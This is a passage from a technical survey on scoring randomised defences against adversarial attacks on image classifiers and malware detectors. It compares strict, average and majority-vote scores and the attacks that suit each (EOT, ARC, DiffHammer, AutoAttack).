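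Fixing the seed hurt purification but not smoothing, probably because the two kinds of defence use noise differently. As Liu and colleagues point out, smoothing takes many draws to approximate a single deterministic answer, whereas purification normally uses one draw. With 100 noisy copies per decision, most of the randomness in smoothing has already averaged out, so fixing the seed changes little. It does remove smoothing's mathematical guarantee, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge, because the proof requires fresh noise. They add that a known seed should in principle make smoothing easier to attack, but their attack did no better with one.

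A defender might try to keep some randomness by choosing from a limited list of noise patterns. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker that knew 128 sets of noise and followed the average gradient over all of them. The classifier's loss rose much less than when the attacker faced only one known set, which suggests that no single change to an image works well against all 128. The test used a single gradient step on 128 images and measured loss, so it does not show how many images would survive a full attack. An attacker who can resubmit has less need for a change that works against every set, because a change that beats a few of them will eventually succeed.

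Purification may also work without randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches near the incoming image for one that a denoising network can reconstruct with the least average error after noise is added. The noise samples used to compute that average are fixed in advance and known to the attacker. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, the defence kept 69.08 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of 85.68 per cent. With a smaller search radius, clean accuracy rose to 91.18 per cent and robust accuracy fell to 48.17 per cent. The paper compares these results with figures of 4.98 to 39.16 per cent for four earlier purification models whose noise the attacker also knew. Because the method gives the same answer every time, an attacker gains nothing by sending the same image again.

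The 69 per cent figure may be too high, because the attack uses only approximate gradients. It runs the real purifier forwards but computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. When Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure at 4/255, it scored an average of 76.27 per cent against an attack with this type of approximation, compared with 69.80 against PGD and 66.62 against their own attack. Hoang and colleagues also ran 200 steps on 1,000 images and still measured 67.9 per cent, but extra steps help little if the gradients point the wrong way. The result is promising, but it does not prove that purification can work without randomness until someone tests the method against attacks that use better gradients or none.

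Lucas and colleagues also prefer deterministic defences because they are easier to test. They propose taking a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and checking a grid of points in it. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same slice, the gradients are probably obfuscated. They tried this on the defence that passes on only the largest values in each layer of the network. The grid found 95 per cent of the vulnerable images that any method found, while a single run of PGD found 63 per cent. On an undefended network, the figures were 98 and 92 per cent. Random noise would blur such a comparison, because a point on the grid could be misclassified on one run and not on the next.

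### A security game with one try per image

Whether resubmission counts is a choice that evaluators make when they define success. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, define it through a game of the kind that cryptographers use:

1. The attacker receives a set of natural images, a perturbation budget, a fixed number of scored submissions and as much of the classifier's code as the threat model allows.
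2. The attacker may query the classifier on any input before submitting.
3. For each scored submission, the attacker hands over a natural image and an altered version of it, with a target label if the attack is targeted.
4. The submission is invalid if the attacker has already made one from the same natural image.
5. If it is valid, the classifier runs once with fresh randomness. The attacker gets a point if the altered image is within the budget and receives a wrong label, or the target label in a targeted attack.

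The attacker's success rate is the number of points divided by the number of submissions allowed. Each image gets one draw, so the game produces a single-draw score. In their experiments, Sharad and colleagues instead computed the average score over 200 repetitions of the classification.

The fourth rule is meant to stop an attacker from changing a few pixels of a successful image and claiming credit for it again. Allowing at most one point per natural image would prevent this just as well, but the actual rule also applies after a failure, so it excludes resubmission altogether. If the game allowed M submissions per image and at most one point, and an attacker sent the same altered image each time, the defence's expected score would be the mean of (1 − p)^M, which is the strict score.

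A system could store its answer to each image and return the same answer whenever that image is resubmitted. An attacker would then gain nothing by resubmitting the exact image, but could still change a pixel or two and get a fresh draw on practically the same image.

### Repeat evasion of malware detectors

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, measured how often the same adversarial example keeps working. The attacker modifies a malicious program so that a detector classes it as harmless. A moving target defence holds several models and changes which one classifies programs, or replaces the models from time to time. The repeat evasion rate is the number of times out of 100 that the same modified program gets past the detector, so it estimates p.

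Only StratDef had rates below 100 per cent. Against programs that the attackers had prepared on substitute models, it averaged 95 per cent on DREBIN (Android programs), 53 per cent on SLEIPNIR (Windows programs) and 65.4 per cent on AndroZoo (also Android). The AndroZoo average may rest on very few programs, because fewer than 1 per cent got past StratDef there in the main test. Three other moving target defences scored 100 per cent because they gave the same answer on every attempt.

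Rashid and Such treat a low repeat evasion rate as an advantage, since the attacker cannot rely on a program that has worked once. This is true if the attacker needs the same program to get past the detector repeatedly. But a rate of 53 per cent is very little protection against an attacker who needs to get in only once. If that rate applied to each program, at least one of five submissions would succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

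An attacker can also find out whether it is worth trying again. Rashid and Such sent the same inputs to each detector 100 times and looked for changes in the answers. StratDef's answers varied by 5.7 per cent on average for DREBIN and 2.7 per cent for SLEIPNIR, enough to show that its behaviour was not fixed.

They also tested detectors in which several fixed models vote. Majority voting returns the more common label, while veto voting reports malware if any model does, so the attacker has to evade every model at once. Veto voting was much harder to evade. On SLEIPNIR, no programs prepared on substitute models evaded it. When attackers instead modified programs step by step in response to the detector's outputs, they evaded veto voting on DREBIN about 20 per cent of the time, while majority voting offered minimal protection.

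The veto causes more false alarms, because one mistaken model is enough to flag a harmless program. Rashid and Such found that its false positive rate was much higher than that of most other defences, and they consider it unsuitable for real use. A veto also needs one answer that is safe to give when in doubt, such as "malware". A classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes has no such answer unless it can reject the input. The votes came from different fixed models, not from repeated draws, so any program that got past either kind of vote kept getting past it.

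### The number of tries must be stated

If the attacker has unlimited tries, the defence will eventually fail on every image where its probability of failure per try, p, is above zero. The strict score is then the share of images on which it can never fail. This share is essentially zero for a defence that adds Gaussian noise, because the noise is unbounded and always has a tiny chance of obscuring the image. A defence with p = 0.3 on every image and one with p = 0.000001 would both score zero, although the first lasts about three tries on average and the second about a million.

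This objection is to leaving the number of tries, M, unstated, so an evaluator can meet it by fixing M. Wang and colleagues chose ten and found that the three purification defences they tested could not withstand even that many. They also prove that an evaluator needs at least M draws to estimate survival over M tries without bias. Many real systems limit retries, and where a limit exists, it is the natural value for M.

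### A strict baseline for unattacked images

Strict scoring also penalises a randomised defence for mistakes unrelated to an attack. Wang and colleagues report clean scores for DiffPure and two other purification methods. GDMP uses the incoming image to guide the denoising, and likelihood maximisation (LM) adjusts the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model.

| Defence | Average, no attack | Strict, no attack | Difference |
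|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% | 14.42 points |
| GDMP | 93.26% | 83.79% | 9.47 points |
| LM | 87.77% | 74.61% | 13.16 points |

DiffPure's strict score was 35.16 per cent under the paper's strongest attack at 4/255. The attack seems to lower accuracy by nearly 56 points if that score is compared with DiffPure's average of 90.98 per cent on unattacked images, which papers normally report as clean accuracy. The drop is about 41 points from the strict score on unattacked images, 76.56 per cent. The other 14 or so points come from drawing ten times and counting the worst result, which lowers the score even without an attacker.

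These mistakes are still a real weakness, because an attacker who can resubmit an image may not need to alter it. The smoothing experiment by Lucas and colleagues measures this weakness. But an evaluator who reports only the strict score under attack makes the attack look stronger than it is, especially against defences whose answers vary a lot. A deterministic defence has the same clean accuracy under every scoring rule, so comparing its strict robust accuracy with that of a randomised defence also requires the randomised defence's strict clean accuracy.

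The baseline should also use as many draws as the attack evaluation. Wang and colleagues draw ten times at every step of the attack, so 30 steps give each image about 300 chances to fail. A matching baseline would test each unaltered image on 300 draws, also in groups of ten, and DiffPure would probably score below 76.56 per cent on it.

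## Majority voting as a score and as a defence

A system that runs a randomised defence K times and returns the most common label is a different classifier from one that runs the defence once. It makes a mistake only when the most common label is wrong, so the majority-vote score is its accuracy. That score does not measure the accuracy of a system that runs the defence once.

Suppose an attack gives every image a failure probability of 0.4 on each draw. A system that runs once is right 60 per cent of the time, but an evaluator who takes the most common of 101 labels will report about 98 per cent. Strict scoring can lead to the opposite error. If the failure probability is 0.1 and the system itself takes 101 votes, it will practically never answer wrongly, but a strict score over the individual draws would be close to zero because almost every image has at least one failed draw.

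*ME-Net* (2019), which proposed a defence that masks random parts of an image and fills them in again, avoids the confusion by reporting accuracy both with and without voting. Under a 40-step attack, the defence had 55.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one mask per image and 59.3 per cent with a vote over ten masks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 29.4 and 33.8 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues got past ME-Net and twelve other defences a year later, so the absolute figures are only of historical interest.

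### The proposal to deploy the vote

Diffusion purification normally runs once per image. Kassis and colleagues argue that this is safe only if the probability of failure is negligible, and they found that it rarely is. Spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier submissions, so an attacker can retry without limit, and even a system that keeps records cannot control the random result of each purification. Kassis and colleagues therefore propose purifying K copies of each image, classifying all of them and returning the most common label. Unlike randomised smoothing, this has no mathematical guarantee, but it needs far fewer copies.

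They go further and recommend the majority-vote score as the standard for all future evaluations of purification. They argue, in part, that the average score counts failed copies when it should count failed inputs. This is a fair objection if the system votes, because one wrong copy out of ten does not change the result. In a system that purifies each input once, however, every failed copy is a wrong answer, and the average score is the accuracy a user can expect. The argument for the new score therefore depends on adopting the new defence. A defender who still purifies once but reports the majority-vote score will often get a better figure without doing the extra computation that voting requires.

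### Why voting sharpens the outcome

A majority vote over many draws almost always classifies an image correctly if p is below one half and incorrectly if p is above it. With two classes, this is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, with draws in place of independent jurors.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that votes are independent, which is rarely true of human jurors because they hear the same evidence and influence one another. A randomised defence fits this assumption better, because it uses fresh noise for each draw, making the draws independent for a fixed image. The theorem applies to each image separately, and voting can't correct the result for an image that the defence gets wrong on every draw.

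Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives the speed of the effect. For p below one half,

P(vote is wrong) ≤ exp( −2K(½ − p)² )

To keep the probability of a wrong vote below δ, it is therefore enough to take

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ( 2(½ − p)² )

Both formulas hold for any number of classes, since a label with more than half the votes always wins. The table gives exact probabilities for two classes and the number of votes the bound requires for an error of at most 1 per cent.

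| Failure probability p | Wrong with 11 votes | Wrong with 101 votes | Votes sufficient for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 0.001% | 58 |
| 0.4 | 24.7% | 2.1% | 231 |
| 0.45 | 36.7% | 16% | 922 |
| 0.6 | 75.3% | 97.9% | none |

The bound is cautious (about 130 votes are enough at p = 0.4), but it shows that halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the number of votes needed. At p = 0.49 the bound is more than 23,000 votes, so a defender can't realistically take enough votes to protect images close to the threshold.

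### When voting helps overall

Voting raises accuracy on images that are misclassified in fewer than half of runs and lowers it on images misclassified in more than half, so its overall effect depends on how many of each the attack leaves. Gao and colleagues analysed a small model in which the effect can be calculated exactly. Each input is a single number, drawn from a distribution with mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and standard deviation 1 for both. The undefended classifier returns the number's sign, and the attacker can shift the number by up to 1. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The defender can move the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the noise, much as one retrains a network on noisy images.

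| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct after attack, among those correct before |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise, one draw | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise, boundary moved, one draw | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Noise, boundary moved, many votes | 84.1% | 59.4% |

(One passage gives 67.7 per cent for the second row, but the formula yields 70.4.) With enough votes, the noise cancels out and the classifier behaves as if it were undefended. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence gains robustness only by making the classifier sensitive to the noise the defence adds, and that voting removes that gain.

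Their measure of robustness leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all inputs that are correct both before and after the attack, which is 50 per cent in every row. By this measure, the noise added no robustness for the vote to remove. It only lowered clean accuracy, so that 50 per cent became a larger share of the inputs the classifier gets right without an attack.

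The balance is exact only because the attacker's budget is 1. With the boundary moved and a budget of 0.5, a large vote raises accuracy under attack from 63.8 per cent for one draw to 69.1 per cent. With a budget of 1.5, the vote lowers it from 36.2 to 30.9 per cent. A weak attack leaves most inputs below p = 0.5, where voting helps, and a strong one pushes most of them above it, where voting hurts. Real images are far more complicated, but the same reasoning applies to any defence whose draws are independent.

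### Abstaining when the vote is close

A plain majority vote returns the same label whether the result is six to four or ten to nil. In randomised smoothing, Cohen and colleagues count the votes for the two leading labels and take the size of the gap into account. If a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large with probability α or less, the procedure returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. The probability of returning a label other than the one that would win with unlimited votes is then at most α.

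The experiments used α = 0.001. With 100 copies split between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes, but with 10,000 copies it needs only about 51.7 per cent. Smoothing therefore abstained less often on ordinary pictures as the number of copies grew.

Ten votes are too few to pass this test. Even if all ten copies agree, a fair coin would give a result that lopsided in about two of every thousand sets of ten flips, so the procedure would abstain on every image. The ten-copy vote that Kassis and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is therefore a much looser decision than a smoothed prediction, although both are majority votes.

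An evaluator also has to decide how to score abstentions. An abstention is a failure for an attacker who needs a wrong label, for instance to pass one person off as another, but a success for one who only wants to stop the system from working. Counting abstentions as errors is the cautious choice, and reporting them separately lets readers apply either rule.

### The certificate and its price

Smoothing's guarantee for an image is called a certificate, and computing one takes three steps:

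1. Run 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies, count how many return that label, and compute a lower bound on its true probability that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
3. If the bound is above one half, certify a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(bound), which is the earlier formula for R with all the remaining probability given to the runner-up. Otherwise abstain.

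Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, while an ordinary ImageNet prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies, n, also limits the certified radius, which can't exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) even if all the copies agree. This limit is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies, 1.5σ for 100 and 0.003σ for ten, so a vote among ten copies can return the right label but guarantees almost nothing about nearby images.

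On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of images as correctly classified within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent within 1.0 and 12 per cent within 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, and the classifiers used for these three results had clean accuracies of 67, 57 and 44 per cent. Kassis and colleagues leave certified defences out of their study because the guarantees cover only small changes and need thousands of copies. That is reasonable for a study of everyday deployment, but a certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no attack-based score can guarantee.

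Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label keeps a clear margin, to stop an attacker from forcing abstentions. In the earlier example, where σ is 0.5 and the leading label wins 90 per cent of noisy copies, requiring it to keep at least 60 per cent shrinks the radius from 0.64 to 0.51. Within that smaller radius, a vote over 1,000 noisy copies will almost never be close enough to cause an abstention.

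### Resubmitting an image to a system that votes

A majority vote over K draws is still random, so an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and hope that one vote goes wrong. If v is the probability that a vote goes wrong, the system survives M tries with probability (1 − v)^M. This is the strict formula with votes in place of single draws. Setting K to 1 gives the strict score from individual draws, and setting M to 1 gives the majority-vote score. The defender chooses K, while the circumstances of the attack determine M.

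For an image with p = 0.4 and two classes, the results are:

| Votes per decision | One decision is wrong | Survives ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 81% |

An attacker with ten tries will nearly always get through an 11-vote system, even though its majority-vote score of 75 per cent makes it look fairly safe. Lucas and colleagues saw the same effect in their resubmission experiment, where accuracy kept falling with repeated tries even with 100 copies per decision.

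More votes can keep up with more tries surprisingly cheaply. The probability of at least one wrong vote in M tries is at most M times the probability for a single vote, so Hoeffding's bound gives

K ≥ ln(M/δ) / ( 2(½ − p)² )

If each vote has a probability p = 0.4 of favouring the attacker, keeping the attacker's overall chance of success below 1 per cent takes at most 346 votes per decision against ten tries. Against a million tries it takes at most 922, less than three times as many. A defender who runs a single draw has no comparable way to offset extra tries. But the calculation assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same image. An attacker who can modify the image will try to push p above one half, where adding votes makes the attack more reliable.

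Abstaining makes resubmission attacks harder but does not prevent them. With α = 0.001, the probability that at least one of ten tries returns a label different from the ideal vote is at most 1 per cent. For 1,000 tries, the upper bound rises to about 63 per cent. The test protects only against chance variation in the votes, so it does not help if the ideal vote is itself wrong.

The defender can also fix the K noise patterns, but this has the same drawbacks as any fixed seed. With p = 0.4 and 101 fixed patterns, about 2 per cent of the possible sets of patterns would misclassify the image every time the attacker sent it, and the rest would always classify it correctly.

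### What the extra votes cost

Kassis and colleagues measured how the number of votes affects two purification defences, using 256 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 steps of AutoAttack. Times are for purification alone on a single A100 graphics processor.

| Votes | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.06% | 35.16% | 91.80% | 8.59% | 5.29 s |
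| 10 | 91.02% | 39.45% | 92.19% | 16.80% | 6.54 s |
| 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 92.19% | 32.81% | 26.53 s |

The attack in the last row was also stronger, because it averaged gradients over 128 draws per step instead of ten. Robust accuracy still rose, so the benefit of the votes alone is probably larger than the increase in the table. DiffPure's strict score hardly changed between 10 draws and 128, going from 17.19 to 17.58 per cent. This fits the idea that extra votes mainly correct the result for images that fail on a minority of draws.

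Part of the rise may come from how the attack was scored. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so each image apparently faced a new vote at every step, up to 100 votes, and a single wrong majority counted as a success for the attack. An image whose failure probability stayed at 0.3 would almost certainly lose at least one of 100 votes with ten copies, but practically never one of 100 votes with 128 copies. If so, the majority-vote scoring was already strict across votes, and a test with one vote on the final image would show a smaller advantage for 128 copies over ten.

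Ten votes added only 24 per cent to the time per decision, because the processor can purify several small images at once and a single image leaves much of it idle. A busy service, however, could fill the processor with 128 different users' images and purify each once in the same 26.53 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds per image. With ten votes, each user's image would take up ten of those places and need about ten times as much processor time.

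Memory also limits how many copies can be processed at once. The largest batch that fitted on the processor was 128 copies for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, where the time per decision rose from about 7 seconds for one copy to about 25 for eight. Larger votes have to run in several batches. Kassis and colleagues tried this and found negligible gains, which suggests that few of their images had p just below 0.5. They recommend ten votes for everyday use on CIFAR-10, 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed, and eight for ImageNet.

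Voting also slows testing. One attack step on CIFAR-10, including the gradient computation, took about 17 seconds with one or ten copies and 53 seconds with 128. An evaluator who saves time by attacking with few copies may overrate a larger vote, because the attack is weaker relative to that vote.

### The case for majority scoring

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that how evaluators should treat randomness is still under debate. Majority scoring has advantages even for researchers who don't plan to deploy a vote, mainly that it makes results easier to reproduce. Suppose an image has p = 0.05 and two laboratories each make 11 draws. Under the strict rule, the image survives with a probability of 57 per cent, so the laboratories will disagree nearly half the time. Under the majority rule, both will almost certainly count it as correct, and one unlucky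 draw or faulty run won't change that result.

For images with a low failure probability, the majority-vote score is less sensitive than the strict score to the number of draws. It is also harder for an attack to win the vote, because it has to change the classifier's usual answer and can't rely on an occasional mistake.

These advantages depend on how far each image's p is from 0.5. At p = 0.5 a majority vote is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the two laboratories will disagree half the time, whereas the strict rule will count the image as lost in both. An attack that stops at the first wrong vote may well leave many images near p = 0.5.

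For a system that runs once, the average score has much of the stability of a majority vote, because one unusual draw out of ten changes an image's contribution by only a tenth.

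## Fitting the attack to the score

Robust accuracy is always measured under some attack, and an attack that suits one scoring rule can be a poor test under another. Attacks suited to different rules differ mainly in what they maximise and when they stop.

### What each score asks of an attack

With two classes, a higher failure probability p helps the attacker under every scoring rule. An attacker with unlimited time would therefore look for the altered image with the highest p, whatever the rule. Real attacks stop long before they find it, and how soon they can stop and still succeed depends on the rule.

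An image with p = 0.3 beats a strict rule with ten draws 97 per cent of the time, and raising p to 0.6 adds less than three percentage points. Against a vote of 101 draws, the same increase raises the attacker's chance of success from practically zero to 98 per cent. An attack that stops at the first failed draw is good enough for the strict score, but it may leave p at 0.3 or far lower. If an evaluator tests a vote on those images, the vote will get most of them right and look safer than it is. To test a vote fairly, the attack has to continue until p is clearly above one half, which a single failed draw cannot establish.

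With more than two classes, even an attacker with unlimited time may want different images for different scoring rules. Suppose the defence misclassifies one altered image on 60 per cent of draws, spread evenly over three wrong labels, and another on 55 per cent, always with the same wrong label. The first image is better against a single draw or the strict rule. But it fails against a large vote, because the true label gets 40 per cent of the draws and each wrong label gets only 20. The second image beats the vote by 55 per cent to 45. To beat a vote, the attacker should pick one wrong label and maximise the gap between its share of the draws and the true label's share, then repeat this for the other likely wrong labels. Most papers use an untargeted attack, which only lowers the true label's share.

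Attacks on systems that average the network's raw scores need a different objective, the loss of the averaged output. The usual attack instead raises the average of the losses on separate draws. For cross-entropy, this average is never smaller than the loss of the averaged output, so an attack can make the average loss high while the averaged output still favours the true label.

Kassis and colleagues did build a separate attack for votes, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels so that the effect survives most draws.

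### What averaged gradients maximise

EOT follows the gradient of the average loss over the defence's randomness,

E_r [ L( f_r(x′), y ) ]

whereas the attacker wants a high failure probability p. These often rise together, but a few draws with enormous losses can dominate the average. Suppose that one image makes the classifier give the true label a probability of 0.0001 on a fifth of draws and 0.95 on the rest. Its average cross-entropy is about 1.88. On another image, the true label gets a probability of 0.4 on 60 per cent of draws and 0.7 on the rest, for an average of only 0.69. With two classes, the first image has p = 0.2 and the second has p = 0.6. The average loss favours the first by a wide margin, although it would lose almost every large vote and the second would win.

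The first image is still useful to an attacker who can resubmit it, because it has an 89 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten tries. Research on ensembles has shown that averaging can also produce an image that fails on no draws.

### Randomised and voting ensembles

A randomised ensemble keeps a fixed list of classifiers and picks one at random for each input. Pinot and colleagues had reported that such ensembles were about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the gain came from the attack used to measure it, PGD on the expected loss. This is EOT without sampling error, because an attacker can compute the exact average over a short list.

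Their explanation starts with linear classifiers for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. If classifier i has weights wᵢ and the ensemble picks it with probability αᵢ, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy loss is

g = −y · Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

where each λᵢ is a number between 0 and 1. PGD would follow exactly this gradient if it were attacking a single classifier with weights Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ. That classifier need not be in the ensemble, so the attack may spend its whole budget on an opponent that does not exist.

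Suppose an ensemble picks one of two classifiers for each draw, with equal probability, and their decision boundaries meet at right angles. The image lies at a distance of 1 from both boundaries, and the attacker may move it by up to 1.2. Moving it straight towards one boundary crosses that boundary and fools the ensemble on half of all draws. The averaged gradient points diagonally, so following it moves the image only 0.85 towards each boundary and crosses neither. An evaluator using only this attack would report no failures, although the attacker could reach p = 0.5 by moving straight towards one boundary. Under the strict rule with ten draws, that direct attack would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

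Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if, whenever every classifier is initially correct and a harmful change exists within the budget, the attack finds one. They prove that PGD on the expected loss is not consistent. In some cases the gradients cancel completely and the attack stops moving.

The paper's own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with those the ensemble picks most often. For linear classifiers, it finds the direction that crosses the current classifier's boundary soonest and adds enough of it to the existing change in the input to fool that classifier, if the budget allows. It then rescales the total change to fit the budget and keeps the result unless the ensemble's expected accuracy has gone up. On CIFAR-10, across five network architectures, a version for neural networks reduced the robust accuracy of two-network ensembles below that of a single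 adversarially trained network. Some training methods deliberately make the gradients of an ensemble's members point in different directions, which can weaken an averaged attack without making the ensemble any safer.

A voting ensemble runs all of its classifiers and returns the majority label, so the attacker has to fool more than half of them at once. Suppose that there are three classifiers, again with boundaries at right angles and at a distance of 1, and that the attacker may move the image by up to 1.5:

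| Attack | Distance moved towards each boundary | Classifiers fooled | Random pick fails | Vote of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all three | 0.87 | 0 | 0% | Right |
| Aim at one | 1.5 towards that one | 1 | 33% | Right |
| Aim at two | 1.06 towards each of the two | 2 | 67% | Wrong |

An attacker can beat a randomised ensemble that accepts repeated tries by targeting one classifier, but fooling one classifier out of three doesn't change the majority vote. To beat the vote, the attacker has to give up on one classifier and concentrate on the other two, and there are only three pairs to try. Five classifiers have ten possible majorities of three, and 11 have 462 possible majorities of six, so attacks on larger ensembles need a quicker way to choose, such as ARC's one-at-a-time search.

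### Whether averaging fails against purification

Wang and colleagues argue that a similar problem arises with purification defences, where each draw is in effect a slightly different classifier. They divide the possible draws into two sets. The first is the largest set that one change to the image can fool, and its draws have a shared vulnerability. The remaining draws have unshared vulnerabilities, meaning that different changes would be needed to fool them. If an attack averages over both sets, they argue, gradients from the second set cancel useful gradients from the first.

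Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to work out at every step which draws belong to the shared set:

1. Purify the current image N times with fresh randomness, and compute the loss and a cheap approximate gradient for each draw.
2. Use these gradients to estimate what further change would fool as many of the draws as possible.
3. Give each draw a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely that change is to fool it.
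4. Average the gradients using these weights, and move the image.

If one change would fool every draw, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary EOT. DiffHammer saves time by sending the weighted gradient back through only one representative purification. Using all ten would have lowered DiffPure's average score by another 3.5 points but taken about ten times as long.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a condition under which averaging does worse than attacking one set alone. Suppose the draws fall into sets A and B with probabilities P(A) and P(B), and that changes r_A and r_B are the best attacks on each. Let L_A and L_B be the losses, defined as increasing functions of the failure probabilities in the two sets. Both must be strongly concave, which means that they fall at least as fast as a quadratic curve on moving away from their peaks, with constants m_A and m_B that measure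 how sharply. The condition is

‖r_A − r_B‖² ≥ 8 · max{ P(A)·L_A(r_A), P(B)·L_B(r_B) } / m

where m is the smaller of P(A)·m_A and P(B)·m_B. In other words, the best attacks on the two sets must be far apart compared with how quickly each stops working.

For example, suppose the change is a single number r and the loss is the log-odds of failure. Half of the draws have a loss of 2 − 3(r − 1)², which peaks at r = 1, and the other half have a loss of 2 − 3(r + 1)², which peaks at r = −1. The average loss is highest at r = 0, where every draw fails 27 per cent of the time. At r = 1, the first half fails 88 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so the overall failure probability is 44 per cent. Maximising the average loss therefore produces fewer failures than maximising the loss on only half of the draws.

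The theorem supports the claim less strongly than it first appears to. If both 3s in the example become 2.1, the theorem's condition still holds, but the failure rate at the compromise, r = 0, is now 47.5 per cent, higher than the 44 per cent at r = 1. A worse average loss therefore need not mean a lower failure probability. The condition also requires the loss on at least one of the sets to fall from its peak to minus three times that value or lower. Cross-entropy is never negative, so an attack that uses it can't meet the condition. The linear ensembles of Dbouk and Shanbhag are better evidence that averaging can fail, because it fails on them with cross-entropy and exact gradients.

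Wang and colleagues also found experimentally that the gradients from the two estimated sets differed clearly in direction, and that ordinary attacks tended to undo at one step what they had achieved at the previous one. When they placed purification in front of an adversarially trained classifier, most of the attacks performed about equally well, which they attribute to less disagreement between the gradients. There were exceptions, such as LM purification with one of these classifiers, where PGD left an average score of 69.37 per cent and DiffHammer left 56.48. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that even a perfect estimate of the average gradient can miss the most effective direction. But they compared it with the best direction for noise the attacker already knows, which does not help an attacker facing fresh noise.

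### The reply that the gradients were wrong

Kassis and colleagues reject the division into two sets. They argue that an attacked image influences every step of the denoising, so an attack can change what the purifier tends to produce and turn safe draws into failures. They state in Theorem 3.1 that averaging correct gradients raises the expected probability of a wrong label over this whole process. On their account, ordinary attacks had looked weak mainly because of programming errors.

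They list several flaws in earlier attacks. A widely used software library rounds the time steps of the denoising process, so the backward pass that computes the gradient can use slightly different times from the forward pass. Earlier programs for GDMP also left out the gradient through its guidance, the comparison with the incoming image. They found a faulty version of Lee and Kim's approximation in DiffHammer's code. Many attacks also purified copies one after another, so they averaged over too few draws.

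Theorem 3.1 does not show that the weighting is unnecessary. It establishes which way the averaged gradient points, but following a gradient uphill can still end at a compromise, as the attack on linear ensembles did even with exact gradients. The theorem also concerns the average probability of a wrong label. That probability can't exceed 1 on any draw, so a few draws can't dominate the average as easily as they can with cross-entropy. The plain attack in the experiments, AutoAttack, uses cross-entropy and one other loss instead.

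The experiments therefore matter more. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with and without DiffHammer's weighting on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using their corrected gradients for both:

| Defence and score | Robust accuracy, plain attack | Robust accuracy, DiffHammer weighting |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, strict | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure, majority vote | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, strict | 7.03% | 7.81% |
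| GDMP, majority vote | 16.8% | 25.39% |

Correct gradients clearly matter. The plain attack left DiffPure with a lower strict score than the 22.66 per cent that Wang and colleagues had reached with their weighting. In the original experiments, the weighting had beaten ordinary PGD, which left 31.05 per cent. (Kassis and colleagues give that figure as 36.91 per cent, having apparently swapped the PGD results for DiffPure and GDMP.)

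The table doesn't show clearly whether weighting helps once the gradients are right. Kassis and colleagues treat the differences in strict scores as random variation and conclude from the majority-vote scores that the weighting does harm. But the strict scores for DiffPure favour the weighting by 18 images, and the majority-vote scores for GDMP are against it by 22. Both gaps are a little over two standard errors if the two runs in each comparison are treated as independent samples, so it is hard to justify dismissing one and relying on the other.

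The scoring rule may explain part of this pattern. DiffHammer concentrates on the largest set of draws that one change can fool, and a set containing 30 per cent of draws is plenty for a strict score. For a majority vote, the set must contain more than half the draws, so concentrating on a smaller set wastes effort. This fits the gain on DiffPure's strict score and the loss on GDMP's majority-vote score, but not the lack of gain on GDMP's strict score. Estimating p for the final images from both attacks, using many fresh draws, would test this explanation directly.

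### AutoAttack accepts a single wrong answer

AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over several draws. Nie and colleagues had noticed that this version was sometimes less effective against DiffPure than the version for deterministic defences. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to how AutoAttack selects its final image from the original and the results of its attacks. It counts a candidate as adversarial after one misclassification.

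One wrong answer is good evidence that an attack works on a deterministic classifier, but weaker evidence for a randomised one, which may answer correctly on the next run. DiffPure gets about one unaltered image in nine wrong on any given run. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer could therefore return an image unchanged, even though the defence might get it right nine times out of ten on re-testing. The attack can also stop partway through, at a weak candidate that the defence happened to get wrong once, instead of searching for a stronger one.

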